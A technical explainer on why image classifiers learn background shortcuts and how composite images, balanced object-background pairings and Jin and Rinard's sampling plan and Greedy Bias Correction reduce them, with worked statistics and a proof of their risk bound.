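# Separating objects from backgrounds in synthetic training images so that classifiers do not learn background shortcuts

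## Why image classifiers learn backgrounds, and how composite images can prevent it

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Programmers train it on pictures that people have labelled, using a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Photographs mostly show things in their usual places, so a network trained on cows in pastures can learn to recognise the pasture and then fail on a cow on a beach. One remedy is to cut the object out of its photograph, or draw it with graphics software, and paste it onto many backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

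The *object* is the thing in the image that the classifier must label, and the *context*, or background, is everything else.

### What training rewards

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 of camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. A classifier that used only the ground, labeling grass images "cow" and sand images "camel", would get 95% of the training images right. On new images with the proportions reversed, where 95% of cows are on sand and 95% of camels are on grass, the same classifier would be right only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

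Training favours such a rule because it rewards anything that predicts the label. The standard procedure, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the average loss over the training images, the loss being a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that has learned nothing gives each animal a probability of 1/2 and incurs ln 2, about 0.693, per image. A network that uses only the ground, and weights it correctly, gives 0.95 to the label that usually goes with that ground. Its average loss is

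−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199.

Learning the ground alone removes about 71% of the loss before the network has learned anything about animals, and the ten exceptional images account for three quarters of what remains. Without exceptions, the ground could remove all of the loss. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this case by asking, "If grass is always present, why pay attention to the cow?"

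A *spurious correlation* is a link between background and label that holds in the training data but not where the classifier is used. A *shortcut* is the rule that the classifier learns from this link instead of learning features of the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on new images sampled in the same way as the training images but fail on images sampled differently. An ordinary test set therefore does not expose them. If the test photographs come from the same pastures and deserts, the rule based on the ground scores 95% there too. Collecting more photographs does not help much either, because cows graze on grass and the new photographs repeat the pattern.

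When the ground and the animal both predict the label, a network can come to rely on the ground partly because it learns the ground faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network fits the spurious feature faster at the start of training: βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious feature and the real one. If α is the share of images in which background and label agree, 2α − 1 is 0.9 for the cows and camels, so the ground needs to be only about 11% stronger than the animal for the network to fit it faster, as a large patch of uniform green easily could be.

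LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a stronger result for a small network. Its inputs are long strings of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries are equal, but the third entry also agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast, which suppresses learning of the comparison between the first two. When exceptions, where the third entry disagrees with the label, become vanishingly rare as the strings grow longer, accuracy tends to 0 on the exceptions and to 1 on the other examples. This happens even with enough data to learn the comparison if the third entry were uninformative. The theorem does not apply to a fixed share of exceptions, such as 5%. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the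 network eventually learns the comparison as well, though it keeps the shortcut.

A few exceptions may help, but average accuracy doesn't show how much. It is better to measure accuracy by *group*, meaning all images that share one label and one kind of background. The example has four groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For the ground rule it is 0%, because the rule labels every cow on sand a camel. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds with the same pattern, in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted every training image, including those 56, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. It had evidently fitted the exceptions without learning from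 them what a waterbird looks like on land.

### A measurement on radar images

An easy way to measure how much a real background reveals is to remove the object and see how much accuracy remains. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) applied this test to synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground from radio echoes. It used two image collections. MSTAR shows ten kinds of military vehicle, and networks have scored near 99% on it for years. ATRNet-STAR is newer and larger, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes.

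Shaya centred a square on each vehicle and trained separate networks on the whole image, the image with the square set to zero, and the square alone. A control on ATRNet-STAR used only a map of the pixels the square covered, to check whether a vehicle's position in the frame predicted its type. Within each test, the square was the same size for every vehicle, so it could not reveal a vehicle's size. Each figure below is the mean accuracy over three training runs, in percent.

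| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | – | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, removing a 96-pixel-wide square from each 128-pixel-wide image left only a thin frame of ground, but a classifier could still identify the vehicle from that frame nearly three times in four. Some of this may be due to repeated backgrounds. Earlier work had found identical ground in MSTAR's training and test images, and ATRNet-STAR's same-scene split assigns images to the training and test sets at random, so near-duplicates can appear in both.

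Accuracy with the vehicle removed shows what the background makes available. It does not show that a network given the whole image uses it. The last row of the table does. Here Shaya trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes, and the networks did 8 points better when they could not see the surroundings. The background had turned from a help into a hindrance, just as the ground does when cows and camels change places. But accuracy on the vehicle alone was still only 30.8%, against 94.7% on held-out images from the training scenes, so the background accounts for a part of the failure and by no means all of it. (The squares also kept a margin of ground: they were 80 pixels wide, around vehicles whose median box was 45 by 45.)

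Pretraining on radar images did not seem to make a network rely more on the vehicle. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than the first network, which had been pretrained on photographs, while their scores on whole images were almost the same. Shaya proposes pasting the vehicles onto other backgrounds as one of the next steps.

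### How to make a composite

A *composite* is an image made by placing a rendered or cut-out object over a chosen background. Making one takes a few steps.

1. Obtain the object. Graphics software can render it with nothing behind it. From a photograph, someone must cut it out with a *mask*, a map that marks which pixels belong to the object.
2. Obtain a background. It can be random noise, a photograph of an empty scene, or a photograph whose own object has been removed. Removal leaves a hole, and *infilling* paints plausible scenery into it.
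3. Choose the pairing, that is, which object goes on which background.
4. Paste. If m is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, each pixel of the composite is m × object + (1 − m) × background.
5. Attach the object's label, whatever the background shows.

A cow cut from a pasture and pasted onto a dune is still labeled "cow". Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automate this cutting and pasting in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, and test sets such as ImageNet-9 recombine photographs in a similar way.

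A blank background is simpler to make than a composite, but it is still a background and can affect how a network represents the object. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) used ten pretrained networks to find other objects of the same category in a large collection of ordinary photographs. When everything around the query object was painted grey, the networks kept between 28% and 67% of their accuracy. The average was 20% for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. In the failed searches, the network's representation of the object had moved closer to objects on plain backgrounds than to objects of its own category. The experiment shows that painting the background grey does not isolate the object. It did not test training on blank backgrounds, because these networks were trained on, and searched among, full photographs. A classifier that must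 later work on cluttered scenes needs to see clutter in training.

Of the five steps, pairing objects with backgrounds is the easiest to overlook. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) varied only the pairing, using the same cut-outs and backgrounds throughout. Li cut eight kinds of animal and vehicle from photographs and pasted each kind onto its own kind of background. Over random pairings, 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy. The average fell to 43.7% on a pairing that was hardest for other classifiers, with airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, and rose to 57.7% on the easiest pairing. Li tested classifiers that were already trained, but the pairing matters in training too, because it determines what a classifier can predict from the background.

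### How a link can survive the pasting

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can still leave the background correlated with the label. The correlation can come from the rule that pairs objects with backgrounds, from chance, or from traces that the object or the editing leaves in the image.

Composite images can still teach a classifier to rely on backgrounds, most obviously when the rule for pairing objects with backgrounds is biased. Someone who wants realistic pictures may paste cows mostly onto meadows, which reproduces the correlation found in photographs. The Waterbirds dataset consists of composites with a deliberate bias of this kind. Choosing backgrounds without regard to the label avoids the problem, as does *full crossing*, a design in which every object appears on every background equally often.

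Even when backgrounds are assigned at random, a finite sample can link them to the animals by chance. If a coin toss decides whether each animal gets grass or sand in ten composites, the probability that the ground sorts at least eight of them correctly, by the old rule or its opposite, is 112/1024, or about 11%. A photograph also has many other features, such as brightness, the height of the horizon, or a dark corner. Among a hundred independent yes-or-no features, about eleven would sort at least eight of the ten composites by luck, and a network may learn any of them. With 100 composites, the probability that the ground has an equally strong link to the animals (80 or more) is roughly one in a billion. In *Learning From Context-Agnostic Synthetic Data*, Jin and Rinard (2020) call such accidental links "spurious signals" and distinguish them from the problem of having too few backgrounds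 to prepare the classifier for new ones.

The two problems need different remedies. *Resampling* replaces the current background with a new one, which adds variety. But if every composite gets a new photograph, each photograph appears with only one label, and a network can fit the training set by memorising the photographs and ignoring the animals. *Reuse* places more objects on a background that has already appeared. If the same dune appears behind a cow in one image and a camel in another, the network cannot use the dune to tell them apart.

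Traces left by cutting out objects are harder to see. If a careless mask includes a fringe of grass around a cow, the fringe still predicts "cow" when the cow is pasted onto a dune. A background can also keep the outline of an object removed from it. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well networks identified individual jaguars from the background alone, as a fraction of how well they did from the animal alone. For one network, the fraction was 0.848 with a jaguar-shaped hole in the picture and 0.516 after the hole was filled in. It fell for 14 of the 16 untuned models compared, so part of the information that seemed to come from the scenery came from the animal's outline.

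Infilling also leaves marks that smoothing the seam may not remove. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traces the success of detectors on infilled photographs to changes outside the infilled area. Many generative models encode and decode the whole picture, which slightly alters every pixel. Putting the real object back while keeping the altered background barely changed how often a detector flagged the image (0.89 to 0.88), but restoring the original background around the generated content cut the rate to 0.11. These marks do not harm an animal classifier if all composites carry them equally, but they become a shortcut if, for example, only the camels' backgrounds went through the infilling model.

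Li checked the effect of pasting by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings and counting the correct answers again. The count changed by more than 8 images in 800 for 6 of the 20 classifiers, and Li left those 6 out of the main comparison. The check is useful, but it measures only the net change in accuracy, and gains on some images can cancel losses on others.

### When the background is honest evidence

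The background often helps identify an object, although the discussion so far has treated it as a nuisance. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against dismissing every regular pairing of object and scene as spurious. Surroundings can help identify a bear whose facial markings are half hidden, but they can also make a cheetah photographed after a rare snowfall easier to mistake for a snow leopard. The paper also cites an experiment on ordinary photographs in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that classifiers scored about 12 to 16 percentage points lower with objects on black, white or noise backgrounds than with natural scenes. The unfamiliarity of these backgrounds may explain some of the drop, for the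 reason Meivar and Avidan give, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Whether a classifier should ignore the background therefore depends on where it will be used. A distant animal on grass might be a blur whose shape favours camel by 3 to 2. Where the old rule holds, grass favours cow by 19 to 1, and if the two clues are otherwise independent, the combined odds are about 13 to 1 for cow. A classifier that ignored the grass would give the worse answer. Where the rule is reversed, the grass also points to camel, and a classifier that kept the old odds would be confidently wrong. There is good reason to let the classifier use the grass if it is known to be staying in the same pastures. If nobody knows where it will be used, training on composites makes its answers depend less on the place, but reduces its accuracy somewhat in the original pastures.

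## How many objects each background must meet: the 2020 sampling plan

The first version of Jin and Rinard's paper, from May 2020, presents a sampling plan for composite images that sets the number of objects, the number of backgrounds, and the number of different objects pasted onto each background. This last number largely determines whether a classifier can predict the label from the background.

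### Objects, contexts and pairings

Jin and Rinard build every image from an object and a background. The *object space* holds all the objects that could appear, and the *context space* holds all the backgrounds. An *observation function* takes one of each and returns a picture of the two together. For composites, it pastes the object onto the background. The label depends only on the object. The method starts from a single picture per class, but each pose or distortion counts as a separate object, so tilting, shrinking or recolouring one drawing of a cow produces many objects with the label "cow".

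No training set can hold every object on every possible background, so a program has to sample from the combinations. Jin and Rinard's plan is meant to guard against using too few backgrounds and linking backgrounds too strongly to objects.

1. Draw n objects from the object space.
2. Draw m backgrounds from the context space.
3. Pair them at random so that every background meets e objects and every object meets me/n backgrounds.
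4. Make one composite from each pair, which gives me composites in all.

Mathematicians call such a pairing a *biregular graph*. One can draw it as a column of objects and a column of backgrounds, with a line for each composite. Every background has the same number of lines, and so does every object. The m backgrounds have e lines each, which makes me lines in total, so each of the n objects gets me/n backgrounds. With n = 40 objects, m = 100 backgrounds and e = 4, the plan yields 400 composites and puts each object on 10 backgrounds. Raising m adds variety, and raising e weakens the link between a background and any one object.

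### When the background stops predicting the label

The link disappears completely under full crossing, where each background meets all n objects, so the condition is e = n. Jin and Rinard print it as e = m, probably by mistake. The two conditions are the same only if there are as many objects as backgrounds. With 8 objects and 4 backgrounds, e = m would put each object on only 2 of the 4 backgrounds. With 4 objects and 8 backgrounds, e = m is impossible because each background would have to meet 8 different objects.

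Full crossing is expensive. For 40 objects and 100 backgrounds it takes 4,000 composites, and it is more than the classifier's task requires. To stop a background from predicting the label, it is enough that every background meets the labels in their overall proportions. If a quarter of all the objects are cows, then a quarter of the objects on each background must be cows. Write n(y) for the number of objects with label y, and e(y, c) for the number of them that background c meets. The condition is

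e(y, c) / e = n(y) / n for every label y and every background c.

Statisticians have long used the same rule to design experiments. *Inter-class orthogonal main effect plans for asymmetrical experiments* (2015) credits it to Addelman, who published it in 1962 as the *proportional frequency condition*. When an experiment satisfies it, researchers can estimate the effects of two factors, such as fertiliser and soil, without confusing one with the other. The paper also studies plans that satisfy the condition for only some levels of a factor. A set of composites might spread cows and camels evenly over all backgrounds but keep the sheep mostly on hills. A classifier could not then use the background to tell cows from camels, but it could still use it to pick out the sheep.

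With L equally common labels, the smallest e that can satisfy the condition is L, with one object of each label on every background. Suppose the 40 objects are 10 cows, 10 camels, 10 horses and 10 sheep. A program can shuffle the cows and assign one to each background, cycling through the shuffled list ten times to cover all 100 backgrounds, and then do the same with the other animals. This takes 400 composites, a tenth of the number required for full crossing.

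Li built a set of test images from 8 object labels and 8 kinds of background. For each combination of label and background kind, Li randomly matched 100 cut-outs one to one with 100 background photographs. Each of the 800 backgrounds therefore appeared with 8 objects, one of each label. The set had 6,400 composites, whereas pairing every cut-out with every background would have produced 640,000.

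A biregular graph does not guarantee this balance, because it counts objects regardless of label. All four objects on a background may be cows. If a program pairs the 40 animals with backgrounds at random, with e = 4, only about 11% of the backgrounds are expected to get all four labels. The difference between distinct objects and distinct labels is easy to miss. In Synthesis AI's *Synthetic Data Research Review* (2020), a blog post on the plan, Sergey Nikolenko writes that several objects on one background force the classifier to ignore it, "since the labels are different". The plan only ensures that the objects are different, so someone has to make sure that the labels differ too.

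### How much a background gives away

The mutual information between background and label is the average amount by which knowing the background reduces uncertainty about the label. With four equally common labels, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. If a background has appeared equally often with k different labels, log₂ k bits of uncertainty remain, so knowing the background removes 2 − log₂ k bits.

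At e = 1 each background has appeared with a single label and reveals all 2 bits. At e = 2 with two different labels, it narrows the answer to two possibilities and reveals 1 bit. If the program draws the two labels at random instead, they coincide a quarter of the time, so the background reveals on average

¼ × 2 + ¾ × 1 = 1.25 bits.

A background gives no information about the label when all four labels appear with it equally often. The table extends the calculation, which is not in Jin and Rinard's paper, and adds the share of training images that a classifier would get right if it had learned which labels go with each background but nothing about animals.

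| Objects per background (e) | Bits revealed, all labels different | Bits revealed, labels at random | Correct from background, all labels different | Correct from background, labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 33% | 56% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.68 | 25% | 53% |

When each background meets four objects with random labels, this classifier still gets 53% of the training images right, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and Rinard remark that random draws can replace the biregular pairing. This works if each background meets many objects. With 40 random labels per background, the average leak is only about 0.055 bits. With only a handful of objects per background, it is worth the small effort of assigning the labels evenly.

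Zero bits is a strong guarantee. If knowing exactly which background is present reveals nothing about the label, then nothing computed from the background can reveal anything either, whether it is the brightness or the height of the horizon. The person making the composites does not need to know which features a network might seize on. (The guarantee covers the background itself, and does not extend to a fringe of grass that came along with the cow.)

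Is it enough for each background to meet most of the labels? Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this kind of design in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They took pairs of attributes with the same number of values each, such as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. In training, every value of one attribute appeared with exactly k values of the other, and the test used the remaining pairings. If colour stands for the background, each background meets k of the labels.

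With three values per attribute and k = 2, a colour gives only log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits of information about the digit. Yet networks that were almost perfect on the pairings they had seen lost around 78% of their accuracy at recognising digits when the pairings were new. The test is severe because every test image had a colour that had never appeared with its digit in training, so a network that used colour as evidence would rule out the right answer. Networks lost only 3% of their accuracy at recognising the orientation of one set of drawn shapes.

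Adding more images of the same pairings helped little. When Uselis and colleagues enlarged the training set fourfold at k = 1, accuracy on new pairings still fell by 60% to 80%. At k = 1 every colour appears with only one digit, so no number of images can separate colour from digit. Accuracy improved when the training set covered more pairings. Networks trained on between a quarter and three quarters of the possible pairings reached 60% to 80% accuracy on the rest, and those trained on more than three quarters exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

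Uselis and colleagues also prove that two pairings per value can be enough in an ideal case, where the network represents each image as the sum of one vector for the first attribute and one for the second, and these vectors overlap no more than the sums make unavoidable. Moving a cow from a meadow to a dune then changes the representation in the same way as moving a camel from a meadow to a dune, so the representations of three of these images determine the fourth. The networks they trained from scratch came close to this structure only after seeing most of the pairings, and large pretrained networks only partly had it. It seems safer to pair every background with every label than to rely on the network to generalize to missing pairs.

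Balancing the labels on each background still leaves a shortcut that full crossing removes. Suppose one dune is paired with a brown cow, a brown camel, a black horse and a white sheep, while across the whole training set black animals are cows as often as horses. The dune alone gives no information about the label, but a network that recognises the dune and detects something black on it can answer "horse" without using the animal's shape. Full crossing prevents this because it makes the background independent of everything about the object, including its colour, size and pose, and not only of its label. A compromise is to pair each background with several objects of each label, for example three cows of different colours, three camels and so on, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

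### Chance correlations with a single feature

Memorising a particular dune harms the network during training, but that dune does not appear in new pictures. Simple features such as brightness do, so if the cows happened to get brighter backgrounds than the camels, the network may use brightness to tell them apart in every later picture.

The likely size of such accidents is easy to work out for two equally common labels. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let b be a feature of the background, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Over N images, the correlation between them is approximately

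r = (1/N) Σ yᵢbᵢ.

If the program chooses backgrounds without regard to the label, r is 0 on average, but it will come out somewhat above or below 0 in any one training set. Its variance is

Var(r) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[yᵢyⱼ] E[bᵢbⱼ],

where E stands for the average over many training sets made in the same way. The N terms in which i and j are the same image each equal 1. The rest depend on how labels and backgrounds go together.

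If the program draws a new label for every image, E[yᵢyⱼ] is 0 for any two different images, even if they share a background. Only the N terms with i = j remain, so the variance is 1/N and the typical size of r is 1/√N. If the program instead draws one label for each of the m backgrounds, two images with the same background have the same y and b, and their term is 1. Each image then contributes N/m such terms, counting itself, so the variance is 1/m and the typical size of r is 1/√m. If every background appears equally often with cows and camels, the positive and negative terms cancel and r is exactly 0. With 10,000 images on 100 backgrounds, the typical correlation is 0.01 with a new label for every image and 0.1 with one label per background.

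Jin and Rinard do not derive these rates, but econometricians know the same mathematics from survey data, where people from the same village or industry resemble each other. Chetverikov, Hahn and colleagues (2023) prove a general form of the 1/√N result in *Standard Errors When a Regressor is Randomly Assigned*. They assume that each unit receives its value of a variable independently and at random, and that this variable is independent of everything else in the data. The textbook formula for the error of the variable's estimated effect then remains valid however the other quantities are correlated, including through repeated backgrounds.

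A single formula covers all three ways of assigning labels. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the factor by which grouping multiplies the ordinary variance as approximately

1 + ρₓρᵤ(k − 1),

where k is the size of a group and the two ρ's measure how alike the members of a group are in each of the two variables. For composites, a group is the set of images that share a background, so k = N/m. The background feature is the same throughout the group, which makes its ρ equal to 1. For the label, ρ is 1 if the background keeps one label, 0 if every image gets a new label, and −1/(k − 1) if the labels balance exactly. The factor is then k, 1 or 0, as above.

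A simulation in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) confirms both ends of the range. It had 40 groups of 10 observations, with a correlation of 0.771 between the random errors within a group. Grouping multiplied the variance by 7.94 for a variable that was constant within each group, and by 0.23 for a variable that averaged out to zero within each group. The formula gives the same values, 1 + 9 × 0.771 and 1 − 0.771. The second value is above zero because the errors within a group were only similar, whereas a reused background is identical except where the object covers it.

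Backgrounds can also cause trouble when they are similar but not identical. Cameron and Miller describe a study of earnings by Moulton in which the errors for people in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. With an average of 387 people per state, that was enough to make the correct standard errors for state-level variables 3.7 times as large as the default ones. A hundred frames from one video of a pasture are much more alike than that, so if all of them are labeled "cow", they count as far fewer than a hundred backgrounds.

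So far the calculation has followed one feature, chosen in advance. A network has thousands to choose from and is free to use the one with the strongest accidental link. For one pair of independent, normally distributed variables, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of r², a beta distribution whose mean is 1/(N − 1), in agreement with a typical r of about 1/√N. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of the largest correlation among many features. If there are d independent features, N times the square of the largest correlation is close to 2 ln d − ln ln d, so the largest correlation is roughly

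√(2 ln d / N).

With 10,000 images and 10,000 features, this comes to 0.043, or 0.040 if we keep the smaller term, which is about four times the typical 0.01. If each background keeps one label, m replaces N, and with 100 backgrounds the strongest of the 10,000 features has a correlation of roughly 0.4.

If a yes-or-no background feature is present in half the images, a correlation of r lets the classifier guess correctly a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the time using that feature alone. That is 52% for r = 0.043 and 70% for r = 0.4. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition for a network to fit a spurious feature faster than the real one, and the factor 2α − 1 in that condition is the same as r here. At r = 0.043, the background feature would have to be about 23 times as strong as the animal for the network to fit it faster, but at r = 0.4 it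 would have to be only two and a half times as strong.

Features of real pictures are not independent, since a bright sky tends to make the whole picture bright, so 10,000 of them amount to fewer than 10,000 independent features. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, correlations among the features did not change the result very much. Networks also combine features, which may matter more. Fan and colleagues' theorem covers combinations too, and implies that the best ten of 10,000 independent features, used together on 10,000 images, would have a correlation of about 0.11 with unrelated labels. Only exact balance removes such correlations for combinations as well as for single features.

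### Reuse against variety

For a fixed number of composites, putting more objects on each background means using fewer backgrounds. The next table assumes 400 composites of the same 40 animals, with the labels on each background mixed as evenly as possible. The last column gives the probability that the training set includes at least one background of a rare kind, such as snow, that makes up 1% of the available backgrounds.

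| Objects per background (e) | Backgrounds (m) | Bits revealed about the label | Probability of including the rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 87% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 63% |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10% |

Each animal appears on ten backgrounds in every row, so the rows differ only in how much the animals share backgrounds. Going from one object per background to four reduces the variety of backgrounds by a fair amount and removes all information about the label from the background. Full crossing removes most of the remaining variety, and its only added benefit is making the background independent of the animals' colour, size and pose. Unless those are a particular concern, e = 4 looks like the better choice here.

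Reusing a background helps only if objects with different labels appear on it. Putting more cows on a background that already has a cow reduces the number of backgrounds needed, but it strengthens the accidental correlations between background features and labels from 1/√N towards 1/√m. If the labels are random, the typical correlation for a single feature stays at 1/√N, the same as if every image had a new background. Balancing the labels on each background reduces this correlation to zero.

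Resampling adds variety. If the program keeps making new composites throughout training, resampling also weakens the accidental links, because N keeps growing and no background returns often enough to be worth memorising. An endless supply of backgrounds, such as computer-generated noise, leaves little need for reuse. Someone with only a few hundred suitable photographs will have to reuse them, and should place objects of every label on each one. Jin and Rinard's image experiments, which use training images as backgrounds, fall between these two cases, and a parameter p controls how often a fresh background replaces a reused one.

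## Reusing training images as backgrounds: the 2021 method and its risk bound

The final version of *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (Jin and Rinard, 2021), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, centres on a procedure that makes composite images one after another, using each finished training image as the background for the next object. To motivate the procedure, Jin and Rinard prove a theorem that relates a classifier's error rate to how much its answers change from one background to another.

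### Measuring the pull of a background

The theorem concerns a classifier with two possible answers, +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". Its answer for object o on background c is h(o, c), and the object's true label is y, also +1 or −1. The classifier is *context-agnostic* if its answer for each object is the same on every background.

An object's *expected classification*, written ō, is the average of the classifier's outputs for it over all backgrounds. Suppose cows are labelled +1 and camels −1. If the classifier labels a cow correctly on 90% of backgrounds and as a camel on the other 10%, then ō = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The *object error* is the distance between ō and the true label, here 0.2, which is twice the share of backgrounds on which the classifier mislabels the cow. α is the largest object error of any object.

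The *context bias* of a background measures how far the classifier's answers on it are from the expected classifications. The distance for one object is 1 − h(o, c) × ō, and the context bias is the average distance over all objects. For the cow above, the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on a background where the classifier recognises it and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 on one where it does not. A dune on which the classifier mistakes most cows for camels therefore has a high context bias. K is the average context bias over all backgrounds.

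The *risk* R is the average of 1 − h(o, c) × y over all objects and backgrounds. The quantity being averaged is the hinge loss, a standard penalty. For answers of ±1, it is 0 when the answer is right and 2 when it is wrong, so R is twice the error rate.

### The theorem and its proof

If α is below 1, then

K/2 ≤ R ≤ K/(2 − α).

The proof needs only one factorisation. For a single object, let d = y × ō, the average agreement between the classifier's answers and the label. The object contributes 1 − d to the risk. Its contribution to K is the average of 1 − h(o, c) × ō over backgrounds, which is 1 − ō². Since y² = 1, this equals

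1 − d² = (1 − d)(1 + d),

so each object's contribution to K is 1 + d times its contribution to R. The factor 1 + d is at most 2, which gives the lower bound. The object error is 1 − d and cannot exceed α, so the factor is at least 2 − α, which gives the upper bound. Averaging over the objects completes the proof. (Jin and Rinard's own proof compares the signs of ō and y and arrives at the same place.)

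If the classifier gets each object right on 90% of backgrounds, then every ō is 0.8 or −0.8 and K = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The risk is 0.2, twice the error rate of 10%. With α = 0.2, the lower bound is 0.18 and the upper bound is 0.36/1.8 = 0.2, which equals the risk. The table compares this classifier with three others.

| Classifier | K | R | α | K/2 | K/(2 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of backgrounds for every object | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
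| Right everywhere for half the objects, on 80% of backgrounds for the rest | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Wrong on 90% of backgrounds for every object | 0.36 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Always answers "cow", with as many cows as camels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | undefined |

Jin and Rinard write that the upper bound is exact only when all objects have the same error. The second row is a small exception because objects that the classifier always gets right add nothing to either side of the inequality.

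### Why the classifier must already be mostly right

The first and third classifiers have the same context bias, although one is usually right and the other usually wrong, because K depends only on how a classifier's answers compare with one another, not on the labels. Jin and Rinard's abstract describes the bound as having "a surprisingly weak dependence on the true labels". The labels affect the bound only through α, and the condition α < 1 means that the classifier must get every object right on more than half of the backgrounds.

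A classifier that always answers "cow" shows why some such condition is necessary. Its answers never change, so it is perfectly context-agnostic and K = 0. But it gets every camel wrong, and with balanced labels R = 1, the same as for random guessing, so no multiple of K can bound its risk.

The factorised proof holds for any α below 2, a condition that only rules out an object the classifier gets wrong on every background. The guarantee weakens as α increases. With α below 1 the risk can't exceed K, but at α = 1.8 it can be five times K.

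A condition that must hold for every object is hard to check, and a single cow at an unusual tilt is enough to violate it. But if a share δ of the objects violates the condition, they add at most 2δ to the risk, because the loss on any answer is at most 2. If one object in a hundred violates it, the error rate can therefore rise by at most one percentage point above the bound that holds for the others.

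In the theorem, K/2 is the probability, averaged over objects, that the classifier gives different answers for the same object on two randomly chosen backgrounds. Under Jin and Rinard's condition, the error rate is therefore between half of this disagreement rate and the whole of it. The lower limit holds because two different answers cannot both be right, so every disagreement includes at least one error. For the upper limit, suppose the classifier gets an object right on a share q of backgrounds. Two random backgrounds then give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least the object's error rate, 1 − q, whenever q is at least one half.

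This argument works for any number of classes, whereas the theorem covers only two. It also allows the error rate to be estimated without labels. Someone could put each of 1,000 animals on two random backgrounds and count how many the classifier assigns to different classes on the two. If there were 180, the error rate would be between about 9% and 18%, ignoring sampling error and assuming that the classifier is right about each animal on more than half of the backgrounds.

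All these averages run over backgrounds drawn independently of the objects, as in a set of well-made composites. In ordinary photographs, objects and backgrounds are correlated. Suppose the composites contain cows and camels on grass and sand in four equal groups, and the classifier is then used in a place where 95% of cows are on sand and 95% of camels are on grass. Cows on sand made up 25% of the composites but make up 47.5% of the new images, which is 1.9 times the share, and the same is true of camels on grass. An error rate of 10% on the composites can therefore rise to at most 19%, which happens if all the errors fall in those two groups. The calculation assumes that grass and sand look the same in the composites and the new images. Neither the theorem nor this extension gives any limit for kinds of background absent from the composites.

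### Greedy Bias Correction

The theorem gives a reason to want a low context bias. Lowering it requires training on backgrounds that mislead the classifier, so that the loss can correct its mistakes. Searching for the most misleading background before every training step would be slow, so Jin and Rinard use the previous training image as the background. An image that the classifier has just learned to call "cow" should contain strong evidence for "cow". If a camel is placed in front of it and the classifier still relies on the background, it will tend to answer "cow", and the loss will penalise that answer.

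They call the procedure *Greedy Bias Correction*. With two classes it runs as follows.

1. Draw a background and choose a label, say "cow".
2. Draw an object with that label and paste it onto the background.
3. Refine the composite, that is, change its pixels slightly to raise the classifier's loss.
4. Train the classifier on the refined composite, with the label of the object in front.
5. Make the refined composite the next background, and switch to the other label.
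6. With probability p, throw this background away and draw a new one. Then return to step 2.

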